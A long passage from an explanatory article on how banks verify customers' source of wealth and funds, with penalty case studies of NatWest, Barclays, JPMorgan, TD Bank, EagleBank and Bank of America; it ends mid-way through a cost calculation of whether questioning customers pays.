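2. Documents that the customer hands over come next. A payslip or a contract adds something, since forging one takes effort and carries a risk. But the customer chooses which documents to show, and may have written some of them himself. The accounts of a company he controls are not much better than his word unless an independent auditor has checked them.
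3. Records that the bank obtains from somebody else are usually the strongest. An extract that the bank orders from a land registry gives the customer no chance to alter it or leave out a page.

A bank can often improve a document's position on this list. If a customer supplies a lawyer's letter, the analyst can call the law firm and ask whether it wrote the letter. She should take the number from a public directory, not from the letterhead. The Basel Committee says that the best documents for verifying identity are those hardest to obtain illicitly or counterfeit, and the same applies to documents about money. *Guidance Part II* (2023), from the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG), says that firms should coordinate their money laundering and anti-fraud checks when opening accounts. Staff who look for forged payslips in loan applications will be good at spotting them elsewhere.

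Even an independent and perfectly reliable record may prove less than the bank needs. A land registry can prove that the customer owned a house without showing who paid for it. A company register may contain only what the company filed. A tax return records what the customer told the tax authority, which is some evidence, since lying to the authority is risky. But a launderer may willingly declare drug money as shop takings and pay tax on it, because the return then makes the money look earned.

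The European Union is about to have an official list of acceptable evidence. AMLA's *Additional information on the source of funds, and source of wealth* (2026), a draft article that the EU's new anti-money laundering authority released for consultation in February, would require information that satisfies the bank that the money comes from lawful activities. Its examples include tax declarations, recent pay slips, audited accounts, loan agreements, property deeds or registry extracts, inheritance papers, contracts of sale and reports in reputable media. The draft doesn't rank them, so a bank could in theory accept a pay slip when it should have asked for audited accounts.

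AMLA finalized its due diligence standards in the autumn and sent them to the European Commission, proposing that they apply six months after they enter into force. Unless they enter into force by about January 10, 2027, they will start to apply later than the regulation they are supposed to explain.

If a widow says her husband was a senior banker but has no documents to prove it, the bank can look up what senior bankers earn. The Singapore paper allows such benchmarks as a test of plausibility but warns against treating them as corroboration. Average salaries can show that a senior banker might have left $2 million, but the bank still needs some evidence that her husband was one.

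### A house sale that almost adds up

Suppose an engineer who earns £60,000 a year receives £480,000 from her own account at another bank. That is eight years' salary, so the bank asks about it. She replies that she has sold her house, and sends the contract of sale and a letter from her mortgage lender. The house sold for £900,000 and repaying the mortgage took £420,000, which leaves the £480,000 she received.

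900,000 − 420,000 = 480,000

The transfer matches the sale price exactly. Fees usually come out of the proceeds, but this example assumes that she paid them separately. Many analysts would close the alert here, but this one orders the title record from before the sale and finds that the engineer had a co-owner with a half share. Her part of the proceeds was therefore only 240,000. The other 240,000 might belong to the co-owner, or it might have nothing to do with the house. The bank can't tell which from the transfer, because the money came from her own account and the bank hasn't seen what went into that account.

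The analyst should now ask an open question about what happened to the other owner's share. If she asks whether the engineer's husband gave the engineer his half, an honest customer will correct a wrong guess, but a dishonest one will say yes.

The answers below would all sound reasonable on the telephone, but they lead to quite different decisions.

| The engineer's answer | What the bank should look for | Decision |
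|---|---|---|
| Her husband owned the other half and agreed that she could receive all the money | The sale lawyer's statement of who received what, and the husband's own confirmation | Accept. If half the money is still his, find out who he is as well |
| They divorced and the court awarded her the whole house | The court order | Accept the full 480,000 |
| She bought out her brother two years ago for 200,000 but never updated the title | The payment to him, and where she got the 200,000 | Keep asking. The sale may explain the deposit, but her salary doesn't obviously explain the buyout |
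| The co-owner has already received his half of the proceeds | Statements from the other bank, showing where the remaining 240,000 came from | Treat 240,000 as unexplained. Report it if she has no reasonable explanation |
| The co-owner is a business associate, and she will send his half to a company abroad | Who he is, who owns the company, and why the money had to pass through her account | Escalate before any money goes abroad, and consider a report |

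The fourth answer conflicts with the amount the customer deposited. If the co-owner got his half, the sale left her with 240,000, but she has deposited 480,000. The conflict is easy to miss because a co-owner normally gets his half, so the answer sounds reassuring. An analyst who was only checking whether the customer had an answer would write it down and ask nothing further.

The lawyer's statement is the most useful next document because it would distinguish between most of these cases. Ideally, the lawyer would send it directly to the bank, though this will probably require the engineer's permission.

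Suppose the first answer is true. The bank now knows where the deposit came from, but it hasn't yet asked how a couple on ordinary salaries came to have 480,000 of equity in a house. The registry and the lender can supply most of the answer. The couple bought the house ten years ago for 700,000, with a mortgage of 520,000. They have paid off 100,000 since then, and the price has risen by 200,000. The remaining 180,000 was their down payment.

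180,000 + 100,000 + 200,000 = 480,000

Rising prices account for 200,000 and monthly payments from salaries for 100,000. The initial 180,000 came from somewhere else, and without it the owners couldn't have bought the house or benefited from the rise in prices. The Singapore paper calls such money "causatively material". It can deserve attention even when it is a small part of somebody's wealth, because the later wealth grew from it.

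The bank probably doesn't need to check where the engineer's 180,000 came from. Two working people may well have saved it or made it by selling an earlier flat, and she presents no other risk. If the customer were the head of customs, the bank would have to take adequate measures to find out, since he might have spent bribes on his first house.

The engineer's deposit may not call for enhanced checks in the United Kingdom after the June changes. The new wording requires banks to consider the nature of the transaction, and a payment of 480,000 is very large for her account but ordinary for a house sale. However, the bank can't know whether there was a house sale without checking. The ordinary duty to monitor the account is enough to justify the first few questions.

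### How the checks fail, and what the file looks like afterwards

The simplest failure is accepting an unsupported explanation of the customer's wealth. The source-of-wealth field in the file contains only a couple of words, such as "family business" or "property", with no dates or amounts. Nobody has estimated the customer's net worth, although the Wolfsberg Group expects an estimate along with the main contributors to it. A reviewer can find such entries in minutes and could also search for them by computer.

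A file can contain many documents and still prove little about where the money came from. A businessman might supply his company's accounts, a valuation by a consultant who relied on those accounts, a lawyer's letter that repeats what his client told him, and a magazine profile based on an interview. All four rely on information from the businessman, so none independently confirms what he says. A reviewer can detect this by noting next to each document who produced it and where that person got the information.

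The Singapore paper warns that a criminal can pass off his money as investment gains by looking up which shares have risen fastest and claiming to have bought them early. The bank can confirm from the price history that the shares rose as much as he says, but it needs the broker's statements to know whether he owned any.

Rich customers also get exemptions. JMLSG (2022), whose guidance the British regulator FCA (2018) calls a key resource for firms, warned that wealthy and powerful clients may be reluctant to provide adequate documents and explanations. A banker afraid of losing such a client may ask for a waiver instead. The Wolfsberg Group accepts that exceptions are sometimes necessary, such as when a longtime customer no longer has the papers. The bank should then record what it tried, why the evidence is unavailable, why the relationship manager is comfortable, and what extra controls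 it has added.

In a bad file, the waiver gives the length of the relationship as its only reason. The person who earns money from the account has signed it, and somebody has renewed it every year without adding any controls. A long relationship can be evidence if the bank has seen thirty years of salary come in. If the relationship manager has only met the customer socially, she is mostly repeating what the customer told her. The Singapore paper would accept a manager's attestation about investment gains only if she has managed the relationship for a reasonable period.

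Some banks ask good questions but don't read the answers. The paper that presents the Singapore case studies notes that "merely obtaining documents is not the end" of the process. In one case, a married couple attributed their wealth to the sale of the husband's 30 percent stake in a technology company for $30 million. They supplied the sale agreement and a certificate showing that they had renounced their former citizenship, but the agreement still identified them by their identity numbers from that country. The husband was supposedly the company's finance director, although he had been a software developer, and nothing supported the price. The bank could see all of this from documents it already held.

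This failure is harder to spot because the checklist is complete. The best sign is a reviewer's note that lists the documents received but uses no figure from any of them. In the engineer's case, the file would contain a title record naming the co-owner, under a note saying "title received, sale confirmed". The bank might have been better off without the record, since it now holds a fact that gives it reason for suspicion and hasn't looked into it.

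Overdue reviews are the easiest failure to measure because each file has a date for the next review. Repeated extensions are a bad sign, especially if the account has changed in the meantime. But a review can also happen on time and achieve nothing, as when two forms a year apart are identical except for the date. Someone has to compare the old answers with the new ones. In another of the Singapore cases, a man applied for an account in 2020, gave up, and came back in 2022 with a different description of his wealth, and either description might have passed on its own.

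### When the bank may stop asking

The engineer's deposit came from the sale of a house, which she bought with a down payment that perhaps came from her parents, who got the money from somewhere too. No bank could trace money back indefinitely, and the law doesn't require it to. The UK regulations require "adequate measures" for political figures, and the Wolfsberg Group says that the purpose is not to verify the exact value of a customer's net worth.

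The Singapore paper offers three principles that work quite well as stopping rules. Materiality means concentrating on the sources that contributed most to the wealth or carry the most risk, then deciding whether the bank can accept what remains. Relevance means looking for the most informative documents about those sources, considering how recent and independent they are. Prudence means making cautious assumptions to fill the gaps. The bank shouldn't assume, for example, that somebody earned as much twenty years ago as today, or that a maker of surgical masks was always as profitable as during a pandemic.

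Together, these suggest that a bank may stop inquiring once it has good enough evidence of where the material part of the money came from and no information it holds contradicts the explanation. The higher the risk, the better the evidence must be. For the engineer, a lawyer's statement and her husband's confirmation are plenty, but similar evidence would be a poor basis for accepting a foreign minister's fortune.

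A small contradiction can undermine the rest of a customer's story, even though a small gap that nobody can document may be harmless. If the engineer's contract gave the wrong address for the house, the bank shouldn't ignore it just because the amounts were right. The Singapore paper likewise rules out using benchmarks to support a customer's story when there is reason for suspicion.

The source of old wealth is the hardest to check. The widow in the Singapore paper inherited $2 million twenty years ago from her husband, a senior vice president at a foreign bank, and her only document is his death certificate. The paper suggests looking for public evidence of his job, comparing the inheritance with what such bankers earned, drawing on what the relationship manager knows of the family, and checking the investments she has made since. Missing documents are weak evidence of wrongdoing, because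 honest people throw away old documents too. If her investments fit the story and she presents no other risk, it seems reasonable for the bank to stop there and not press her for a will that no longer exists.

When the money was a gift, the bank has to trace it back at least one more step, because "my father gave it to me" explains how the customer got the money but not how it was earned. In another case from the paper, a man said that a $6 million investment was a gift from his family, whose restaurants earned about $2 million a year. The gift would equal three years of the restaurants' entire earnings, which is possible but a lot to give away. The paper recommends comparing the restaurants with similar businesses and confirming that the owners are his relatives, with some tact about family relationships. If the restaurants turn out to be real and profitable enough, the bank doesn't need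 to find out how the family financed the first one.

A bank can also reach a point where it still isn't satisfied but more questions won't help. The Wolfsberg Group says the bank may then refuse the customer, raise the risk rating, restrict the account, monitor it more heavily, or end the relationship. The bank has to choose something, and it may also have to file a report. It should not keep asking the same question just to make the file look active.

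Limiting the inquiry according to risk makes it affordable for banks and spares most customers many intrusive questions. The Singapore paper proposes two tiers for ordinary retail customers who present some risk related to their wealth. The bank collects basic information from all of them and checks it independently only if the risk is material. Foreign political figures and people linked to bribery or fraud by credible news reports go directly into the higher tier. For others, the bank considers factors such as the size of the balance, the amount passing through the account and whether the customer is a citizen of a country that sells citizenship.

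The bank sets its own thresholds for balances and payments and, according to the paper, should review them periodically. If it requires independent checks only above $5 million, it will know very little about customers who keep $4.9 million. The bank might have a good reason for that figure, such as a study of its past cases, or it might have chosen it to avoid hiring more analysts to check more customers. An examiner should therefore ask to see how the bank arrived at it.

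## Banks punished for ignoring obvious signs

Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer in the north of England, deposited far more than the phone shop. The dealer's bank, National Westminster (NatWest), expected to handle no cash for the business, but it deposited about £264 million in cash.

### NatWest and the gold dealer

NatWest first turned the company down in 2011 as too risky. Cockerill (2021), the judge who later sentenced the bank, writes in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc* that the relationship manager then resubmitted the application with more information. He described a business that bought gold with cash from a currency exchange firm and sold it the same day for electronic payment, with predicted sales of £15 million a year. NatWest accepted the company as a high-risk customer, on condition that the manager stay close to the account and review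 it after six months. The bank has no record that he did the review.

Until November 2013, customers paid Fowler Oldfield electronically and the company withdrew cash to buy gold. That month it began depositing cash and paying gold suppliers electronically. Its cash deposits grew from £149,000 in November 2013 to £2.4 million in June 2014, and later peaked at £1.8 million a day. Over about five years the company deposited £365 million in all, nearly five times what the forecast implied.

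A month after the reversal, Fowler Oldfield's risk rating in NatWest's records fell from high to low. The bank was reclassifying customers in bulk at the time, and the company's recorded business had changed from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores". That may be why the rating fell, but NatWest never established the cause.

Many NatWest employees saw that something was wrong with Fowler Oldfield's deposits. Some of the cash arrived in black bin bags that tore under its weight, and some branches took in more than their safes could hold. Staff at a cash center in Washington, a town in north-east England, noticed large numbers of Scottish notes and a musty smell, which suggested that the money had been in storage for a long time. They set up a team to watch the deposits. The manager of another cash center thought it was the most suspicious activity he had seen. Staff made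 11 internal reports and the monitoring software raised 10 alerts, although some branches that took in between £12 million and £43 million reported nothing. In July 2014 the National Crime Agency sent NatWest a formal request for information about the company. NatWest still filed no suspicious activity report on it until the bank learned of a police investigation in 2016.

The obvious question was why a gold dealer had started to receive so much cash, and from whom. The relationship manager said the company had changed its business model, and nobody tested this explanation. NatWest's investigators looked into the account 19 times between the reversal and March 2016, but their records contain no assessment of whether the new business model was credible. They relied on the manager, and for most of that time they couldn't open the system where he kept his notes. In June 2014 he had written there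 that the change was "significant" and had money laundering implications.

The investigators worked in a new office where staff had little experience and turnover was high, and managers pressed them to close alerts within 30 days. The software learned from their decisions, so each alert they closed made another less likely. Worse, it mistook cash paid in at cash centers for checks.

NatWest pleaded guilty to three offenses under the Money Laundering Regulations 2007: failing to monitor the account adequately, failing to match its monitoring to the risk, and failing to apply enhanced monitoring. It was the first bank convicted under those regulations. These are strict liability offenses, so the prosecution didn't have to prove what anyone knew or intended. Nobody suggested that the bank had deliberately flouted the rules.

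Cockerill based the fine on the £287.8 million that Fowler Oldfield had paid in during the period of the charges. She took off 40 percent because the bank had not itself committed money laundering, then doubled the result for medium culpability. She added 15 percent so that managers and shareholders would feel the fine's effect, and took off a third for the guilty plea.

287.8 × 0.6 × 2 × 1.15 × ⅔ ≈ £264.8 million

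NatWest had lost a little money on the customer, because an unpaid loan exceeded the fees the bank earned. Cockerill acknowledged that it was somewhat artificial to fine a bank heavily when it had gained nothing. But she considered NatWest "functionally vital" to the scheme, since the money could not have been laundered effectively without the bank.

The bank's chairman and chief executive wrote to the court expressing "deep regret" and promised to spend another £1 billion on financial crime controls over five years. NatWest's lawyer blamed too much reliance on a relationship manager who saw the customer often and may have come to trust him. That may well explain the manager's behavior, but it doesn't explain the behavior of the investigators, whose job was to challenge him, or the bank's slowness to fix its software. The accounting firm KPMG had pointed out in 2011 that NatWest's software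 monitored high-risk customers the same way as others, and the bank didn't change this until 2016.

The FCA also fined a second bank, Barclays, £39.3 million over its handling of Stunt & Co, another gold business, which had received tens of millions of pounds from Fowler Oldfield (*Final Notice*, 2025). Ten years earlier, Barclays had paid a larger fine in a case where it knew which questions it was not asking.

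### Barclays and the clients it didn't want to inconvenience

In 2011 and 2012 Barclays arranged a £1.88 billion investment for several extremely rich, politically exposed clients. It was the largest deal of its kind the bank had done for individuals, and it brought in £52.3 million. One senior manager said it could be the "deal of the century", according to The News International's *Barclays fined for lax crime checks in deal of century* (2015).

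The clients' political positions and the size of the deal already called for enhanced due diligence. Barclays also gave the clients an unusual degree of secrecy. The FCA found that the bank had agreed to keep the details confidential even from most of its own staff, and to pay the clients up to £37.7 million if it broke that agreement. It kept its due diligence records on paper, outside its computer systems, and few employees knew where they were. Rich people can have honest reasons to want privacy, but a bank that promises this much of it should ask what those reasons are.

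Barclays did not obtain information that the rules required, because it did not want to inconvenience the clients. It never properly established the purpose of the deal, and it did too little to corroborate where the clients' wealth and the money for the deal came from. The trade publication WealthBriefing reports that Barclays, despite its own procedures, did not refer the deal to the relevant risk committee, have its in-house experts analyze it, or pay an outside firm to fill gaps in what it knew about the clients' wealth. Barclays checked these clients less thoroughly than it checked lower-risk clients.

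The FCA fined Barclays £72.1 million for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. It did not need to show that the money was dirty. It made no finding that the deal involved any crime, and it did not criticize the clients. Of the fine, £52.3 million was the revenue from the deal. The other £19.8 million, about 1 percent of the deal's value, was punishment, after a 30 percent discount because Barclays settled early.

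The Barclays case is the clearest example among the six of a bank choosing not to ask. But nothing the FCA published shows that anyone at Barclays thought the money was probably criminal, so on that evidence it wasn't willful blindness. A banker might avoid a question because she dreads the answer, or because she expects a boring answer and an annoyed client. If she only wants to avoid annoying the client, she has still broken the due diligence rules, but she isn't avoiding confirmation of something she already believes.

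### JPMorgan and Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying investors with other investors' money and inventing the profits. From about 1986 until his arrest in December 2008, he ran it almost entirely through accounts at JPMorgan Chase and its predecessor banks. About $150 billion passed through those accounts.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A* (2014), the bank admitted to a long series of missed warnings:

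- From the mid-1990s, bankers noticed that Madoff and one of the bank's richest private clients were sending each other tens of millions of dollars almost every day. The payments made Madoff's balance look larger than it was, which earned him extra interest. Another bank investigated its part in these payments, found no legitimate business purpose, reported them and closed Madoff's account. JPMorgan made the private client repay the interest and let the payments continue. They reached $6.8 billion in December 2001 alone.
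- In 1998 a fund manager at the bank thought Madoff's returns were "possibly too good to be true" and saw too many red flags to go on considering an investment.
- On January 3, 2007, the account received $757 million in one day, 27 times its recent daily average, and the monitoring software raised an alert. The investigators tried to open Madoff's customer file and got an error message. They looked at his company's website and closed the alert.
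- In June 2007 the investment bank's chief risk officer heard from a colleague over lunch that people suspected Madoff of running a Ponzi scheme, and that there was an article about it. A junior employee searched for the article without success. It was a 2001 piece in *Barron's* with the title "Don't Ask, Don't Tell".

The chief risk officer had just declined a proposal to put more than $1 billion of the bank's money at risk with Madoff, explaining that "we don't do $1 [billion] trust me deals". But after a phone call with Madoff, the officer approved up to $250 million.

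The banker responsible for Madoff's account certified every year that the relationship met the bank's standards, but he knew little about the account. He believed that it paid Madoff's rent and other routine expenses and that it probably held tens of millions of dollars, although by 2008 it held as much as $5.6 billion.

In October 2008 an analyst in London looked into Madoff because the bank wanted to reduce its exposure to hedge funds. The analyst could find no proof that Madoff's assets existed, and described fund managers who were too afraid to question him seriously while the returns were good. A colleague joked about visiting Madoff's little-known accountant to make sure the office wasn't a car wash. On October 29 the bank reported Madoff to the British authorities, explaining that his returns appeared "too good to be true - meaning that it probably is".

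JPMorgan also withdrew most of its own money from funds linked to Madoff, reducing its investment from $369 million at the start of October to $81 million by the time of his arrest.

The bank filed no report in the United States. The London officer who had made the British report telephoned the head of anti-money laundering in New York, failed to reach him, and tried nobody else on the American team. A senior compliance officer in the United States received the analyst's memo and discussed it with colleagues in a hallway. One of them then found the *Barron's* article on his own initiative. The senior officer later said the article's age had reassured him because he thought regulators had probably already looked into the matter.

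Nobody asked to see Madoff's account. An analyst who opened it would have found billions of dollars coming in from investors and going back out to investors, with no sign of the share trading he claimed to do. The account held about $3 billion when the bank made its report in Britain, and $2.45 billion of that left the account in the next five business days.

Prosecutors charged JPMorgan with willfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money laundering program and willfully failing to report suspicious transactions, both felonies. They agreed to drop the charges if the bank kept its promises for two years, an arrangement called a deferred prosecution agreement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014) points out that such an agreement, unlike a typical civil settlement, requires the company to admit criminal liability. JPMorgan paid $1.7 billion for Madoff's victims and $350 million to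 the OCC. FinCEN assessed a penalty of $461 million.

JPMorgan acknowledged that it "could have done a better job pulling together various pieces of information", in a statement quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *JPMorgan to Pay More Than $2 Billion for Madoff Oversight Failure* (2014). A spokesman said the bank did not believe any employee had knowingly assisted Madoff's fraud, according to a news report republished by the campaign group Better Markets.

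JPMorgan's explanation resembles the phone shop example, in which a clerk, a teller and a lawyer each know one harmless fact. But the London analyst's memo set out the case against Madoff in one document, and the bank's compliance officers read it. Prosecutors didn't have to combine what different employees knew, because they could charge the bank with having no reliable way to pass such a memo to the people who monitored the account.

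The London staff were not willfully blind, since they investigated Madoff and reported him. The senior compliance officer in the United States could meet the strict test if he thought fraud highly probable and chose not to look at the account. He doesn't meet it if he sincerely thought the regulators had cleared Madoff, even though that was a poor reason not to look at an account in his own bank.

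### TD Bank and the price of looking

JPMorgan's monitoring software flagged $757 million, but TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, excluded most of its customers' transactions from its software.

In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to federal crimes. According to the Justice Department's announcement, senior executives had enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", which required the budget to stay the same each year even though profits and risks were growing. The bank left domestic electronic transfers of the kind used for wages and bills, most checks and several other types of transaction out of its automated monitoring. Between January 2018 and April 2024 it did not monitor about 92 percent of its transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion. Regulators and the bank's own auditors had repeatedly warned about weaknesses in the monitoring program.

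Branch staff could see some of the activity that the software couldn't detect. One money laundering network moved more than $470 million through the bank, much of it in large cash deposits. After the network bought over $1 million of bank checks with cash in a single day, one employee asked a colleague how that was not money laundering, and the colleague replied, "Oh it 100% is." The network also gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

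Asking whose money it was would have helped most. Employees often didn't record in their currency reports that the man who ran the network was the person bringing in the cash. In a separate scheme, employees took bribes to help launderers move money to Colombia.

TD Bank admitted conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, to fail to file accurate currency reports, and to launder money. It was the only one of the six banks to plead guilty to a money laundering offense. *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (Wiseman and Amiri, 2026) puts TD's total settlement at about $3 billion. The OCC also capped the size of the bank's American business, which may hurt it more than the fine. TD's chief executive apologized and accepted full responsibility.

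The executives and the branch employees were at fault in different ways. An employee who is "100%" sure that she is watching money laundering has actual knowledge, so she isn't willfully blind. The executives had decided not to check most transactions, without any particular criminal in mind and apparently to save money, so they weren't willfully blind either. But a bank that never checks electronic transfers is at least as useful to a criminal as one that deliberately ignores his.

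### EagleBank and the chief executive's friend

EagleBank, a community bank near Washington, D.C., saw its customer's fraud very clearly and let it go on for more than a decade.

The fraud was check kiting, which exploits the delay before a check clears. A man with no money writes a $50,000 check on his account at one bank and deposits it at another. The second bank lets him spend the money before it finds out the check is worthless. He covers the first check with one from another account, and repeats this with larger checks until a bank stops paying and bears the loss.

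The customer ran a trucking company with his father, a friend, neighbor and business partner of EagleBank's founder and chief executive. EagleBank admitted the facts in a June 30 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). It had closed the company's account for kiting in 2009 and later took the company back as a customer. In December 2011 an employee wrote in bold type that "kiting is indicated". The relationship manager replied that the bank was about to finalize a roughly $5 million loan to the company and that the father was the chief executive's "dear friend". He asked colleagues to warn the chief executive before they did anything. Another senior officer asked when the bank would stop the activity.

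In 2014 a compliance analyst recommended closing the customer's account, subject to management approval, but the bank recorded no decision. The customer used to deliver several days' worth of checks at once, each with a different date, and bank staff would process each check on its date. Someone with money in his account has little reason to do this, but according to the agreement, the bank's representatives "never asked" him to explain it.

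In October 2016 the bank's analysts found that the company's deposits and withdrawals had departed from their usual level by $125.7 million. They wrote that they couldn't definitively determine the cause, speculated that a trucking company's business might fluctuate, and repeatedly recommended no further review. They also treated earlier months of similar activity as evidence that the latest month was normal, which would make a fraud seem less suspicious the longer it lasted.

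In May 2017 another bank asked EagleBank whether the customer's payments were normal business. The EagleBank manager handling the account wrote to tell the customer to expect a call. The other bank froze his accounts, and EagleBank's staff quickly returned enough of his checks to avoid a loss. The other bank lost nearly $6.3 million. EagleBank's chief executive congratulated his staff in capital letters, and another executive remarked that the other bank seemed to have been left "holding the hot potato".

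That September, EagleBank's chief anti-money laundering officer wrote a memo of about 21 pages recommending that the bank close the accounts. Five weeks later, the officer withdrew the recommendation in a short memo, reasoning that the company could now receive money only by wire. The kiting continued, and EagleBank caught the customer again in June 2020 but kept his accounts open because he still owed the bank money. He pleaded guilty to bank fraud that November, and the bank closed his deposit accounts the following April.

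In the U.S. Department of Justice's *EagleBank Agrees to Pay More than $9.7 Million*, prosecutors alleged that senior executives "repeatedly overrode" compliance staff. The agreed facts are less clear-cut, because sometimes nobody recorded a decision, and in 2017 the compliance officer gave way in writing. But they leave little doubt about why the accounts were so hard to close.

EagleBank had filed suspicious activity reports on the customer in 2010, 2014, 2017 and 2020, so it had not completely hidden him from the government. Prosecutors based the case on the duty to maintain an adequate program. The bank admitted willfully violating this duty and agreed to pay about $9.8 million, including $736,515 it had earned in overdraft fees from the fraud. Under this non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors will file no charges if the bank cooperates and improves its controls for a year. EagleBank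 also accepted responsibility and promised not to contradict the agreed facts in public.

Willful blindness is too mild a description of much of this. An executive who has read that a customer is kiting, and thanks his staff for making sure that the loss falls on someone else, already knows the truth. There was some avoidance at lower levels, such as the failure to ask about the dated checks. But the account's manager was trying to keep other people from finding out when she warned the customer in October 2017, with government examiners due the next month, that his late loan payments would "cause people to start asking more questions".

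### Bank of America's thresholds

Bank of America's case concerned its systems, and the public accounts contain much less about individual customers. In its *Consent Order* (2024), the OCC found a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for when alerts should lead to an investigation. It also found that the bank had too few resources to investigate cases. If a bank sets such a threshold too high, its software can detect something odd about a phone shop without any employee having to ask the shopkeeper about it.

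The bank neither admitted nor denied those findings. A spokesperson told reporters that the work done so far "positions us well" to meet the order's requirements, according to The Wealth Advisor.

In October 2026 the bank admitted more, accepting FinCEN's account of violations that began in January 2018 and continued until July 2025, about six months after the OCC's order. It had reported suspicious transactions late and had been slow to respond to payments from third parties it couldn't identify. It hadn't asked who was paying or what they had to do with the customer. According to *FinCEN Hits Bank of America With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over AML Failures* (2026), the risks that the bank failed to report included Chinese money laundering networks and illicit finance along the border with Mexico.

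FinCEN's $1.2 billion penalty includes $750 million credited to the OCC, that agency's largest fine ever. Wiseman and Amiri rank the whole action third in the Treasury's history, behind those against TD Bank and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The penalized bank also paid $11.6 million over apparent sanctions breaches. It said it was far along in fixing the problems.

The bank admitted willfulness only in the civil sense, so nobody had to settle whether it had been reckless or willfully blind.

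Other financial firms, including American Express, also received penalties in 2026. In August, FinCEN assessed $125 million against UBS Financial Services, which the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke describes as the largest Bank Secrecy Act penalty ever imposed on a broker-dealer. The previous record was $80 million against Canaccord Genuity, set five months earlier, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026).

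### Was it suspicion, avoidance or neglect?

Under the strict American test, a bank is willfully blind only if it believes that something is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. Most of the six banks met no more than one of these conditions.

| Bank | Did anyone suspect? | Did anyone deliberately avoid finding out? | Ground for punishment | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatWest | Yes, staff who handled the cash, and many reported it | Not shown | Inadequate monitoring, with no need to prove intent | £264.8 million |
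| Barclays | Not shown | Yes, to avoid inconveniencing clients | Lack of due skill, care and diligence | £72.1 million |
| JPMorgan | Yes, strongly in London | Unclear for the US compliance officer | Inadequate program and no US report | $1.7 billion, plus regulators' penalties |
| TD Bank | Yes, some branch staff were certain | Executives left most transactions unmonitored, apparently to save money | Program and reporting failures, and conspiracy to launder money | About $3 billion |
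| EagleBank | Yes, and some executives knew | Staff never asked about the dated checks, but executives mostly tolerated what they knew | Willful failure to maintain a program | $9.8 million |
| Bank of America | Yes, at least by the time of the late reports | Not settled by the admission | Program, due diligence and reporting failures | $1.2 billion |

EagleBank comes closest to meeting the strict test, and arguably goes past it into actual knowledge. The same is true of some employees at TD Bank's branches. Whether JPMorgan meets the test is open to argument. On the published facts, Barclays and NatWest do not. Barclays avoided the questions but was not proven to believe that the answers would be bad, while NatWest's staff did believe this but tried to do something about it. Whether Bank of America meets the test is unclear.

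Prosecutors and regulators didn't need to prove willful blindness in any of the six cases. They punished all the banks at least partly for weak controls or careless checks, which are far easier to prove than what somebody believed.

The size of these penalties is a poor guide to how badly the banks behaved, and ranking the banks by it would almost reverse the order of blame. EagleBank paid by far the least, although its executives knew about the fraud. NatWest paid about £265 million in a case where nobody alleged deliberate wrongdoing. Part of the reason is that much more criminal money probably went through NatWest, which is also a far larger bank and so needs a larger fine to deter it. Scaling fines like this sensibly pushes banks to spend more on controls.

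### Settlements and the people who weren't charged

All six cases ended by agreement. NatWest and TD Bank pleaded guilty, JPMorgan and EagleBank made deals with prosecutors, and Barclays and Bank of America settled with regulators. No judge or jury had to decide whether a banker's failure to ask counted as knowledge, so the cases add almost nothing to the law on that question. JPMorgan's agreement states that it reflects the "unique facts" of the case and is not intended as precedent.

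A bank has good reasons to settle even if it might win. A trial is slow, and a conviction could threaten its license. Settling early also earned Barclays 30 percent off the punitive part of its fine and NatWest a third off. By settling, the government avoids the risk that a jury will acquit, as one acquitted Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy of the Bank of New England.

The agreed facts are still good evidence. Many consist of emails that employees wrote at the time, and a bank is unlikely to admit embarrassing things that aren't true. But the two sides choose which emails to include, and the employees who wrote them usually have no say. Another message might show that the senior compliance officer at JPMorgan was more worried, or less worried, than he later claimed. In NatWest's case, a judge examined the agreed facts and set a higher fine than the bank's lawyer had urged, but she had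 no reason to test whether anyone had lied about what they suspected.

Few individuals have faced charges. Prosecutors charged nobody at JPMorgan, and the FCA charged nobody at NatWest, although 11 people connected with the cash deliveries to Fowler Oldfield had pleaded guilty by the time the bank was sentenced. In 2015 the FCA fined Barclays over its deal but fined no individuals. Stuart McWilliam of the campaign group Global Witness complained that the bosses had been "nowhere to be found" and that fines were not enough of a deterrent. The FCA had found it unclear which senior managers were in charge, which made it harder to blame any of them.

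By the time TD Bank pleaded guilty, prosecutors had charged two insiders and more than twenty other people, but not the executives who had held the budget flat. This pattern is common because it is easier to prove a guilty mind in a branch employee who takes a bribe than in an executive who refuses to pay for better software and can say he was controlling costs.

Binance is an exception. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, received a four-month prison sentence in 2024 for letting criminals use his platform, although President Trump pardoned him the following year. Zhao ran the company himself, so prosecutors could easily identify the person responsible.

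EagleBank may be the best test of whether this will change. Its agreement protects no individuals, and prosecutors cited the "knowledge and involvement" of former senior executives as one reason for its terms. That fits the Justice Department's policy since December 2025 of generally pursuing companies only where it could also charge a person. Regulators banned the former chief executive from banking in 2022 and fined him $521,000, according to Banking Dive, but over alleged insider lending, a separate matter. The emails about the kiting are now public, but most date from 2011 to 2017. The time limit for prosecution is usually five years for federal crimes and ten for bank fraud, so much of what the emails describe may already be too old to prosecute.

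## Whether questioning customers works

If the phone shop's bank asks about the cash, it pays for the inquiry immediately and may lose a profitable customer, whereas any penalty for not asking may come years later or never. Whether staying ignorant is cheaper depends largely on how often ignorance counts as a legal excuse.

### When ignorance pays

Let *c* be the cost of an inquiry and *q* the probability that it uncovers a crime, in which case the bank loses the customer's revenue, *R*. If the bank doesn't ask, the crime may come to light anyway, with probability *p*, and expose the bank to a penalty, *F*. The bank pays only in a share *s* of those cases, where its ignorance is no excuse. Not asking is cheaper when:

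c + qR > s × q × p × F

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an inquiry costs $2,000 and has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime. The customer brings in $200,000 in revenue, and an undetected crime has a 5 percent chance of leading to a $10 million penalty.

- Asking: 2,000 + 0.1 × 200,000 = $22,000
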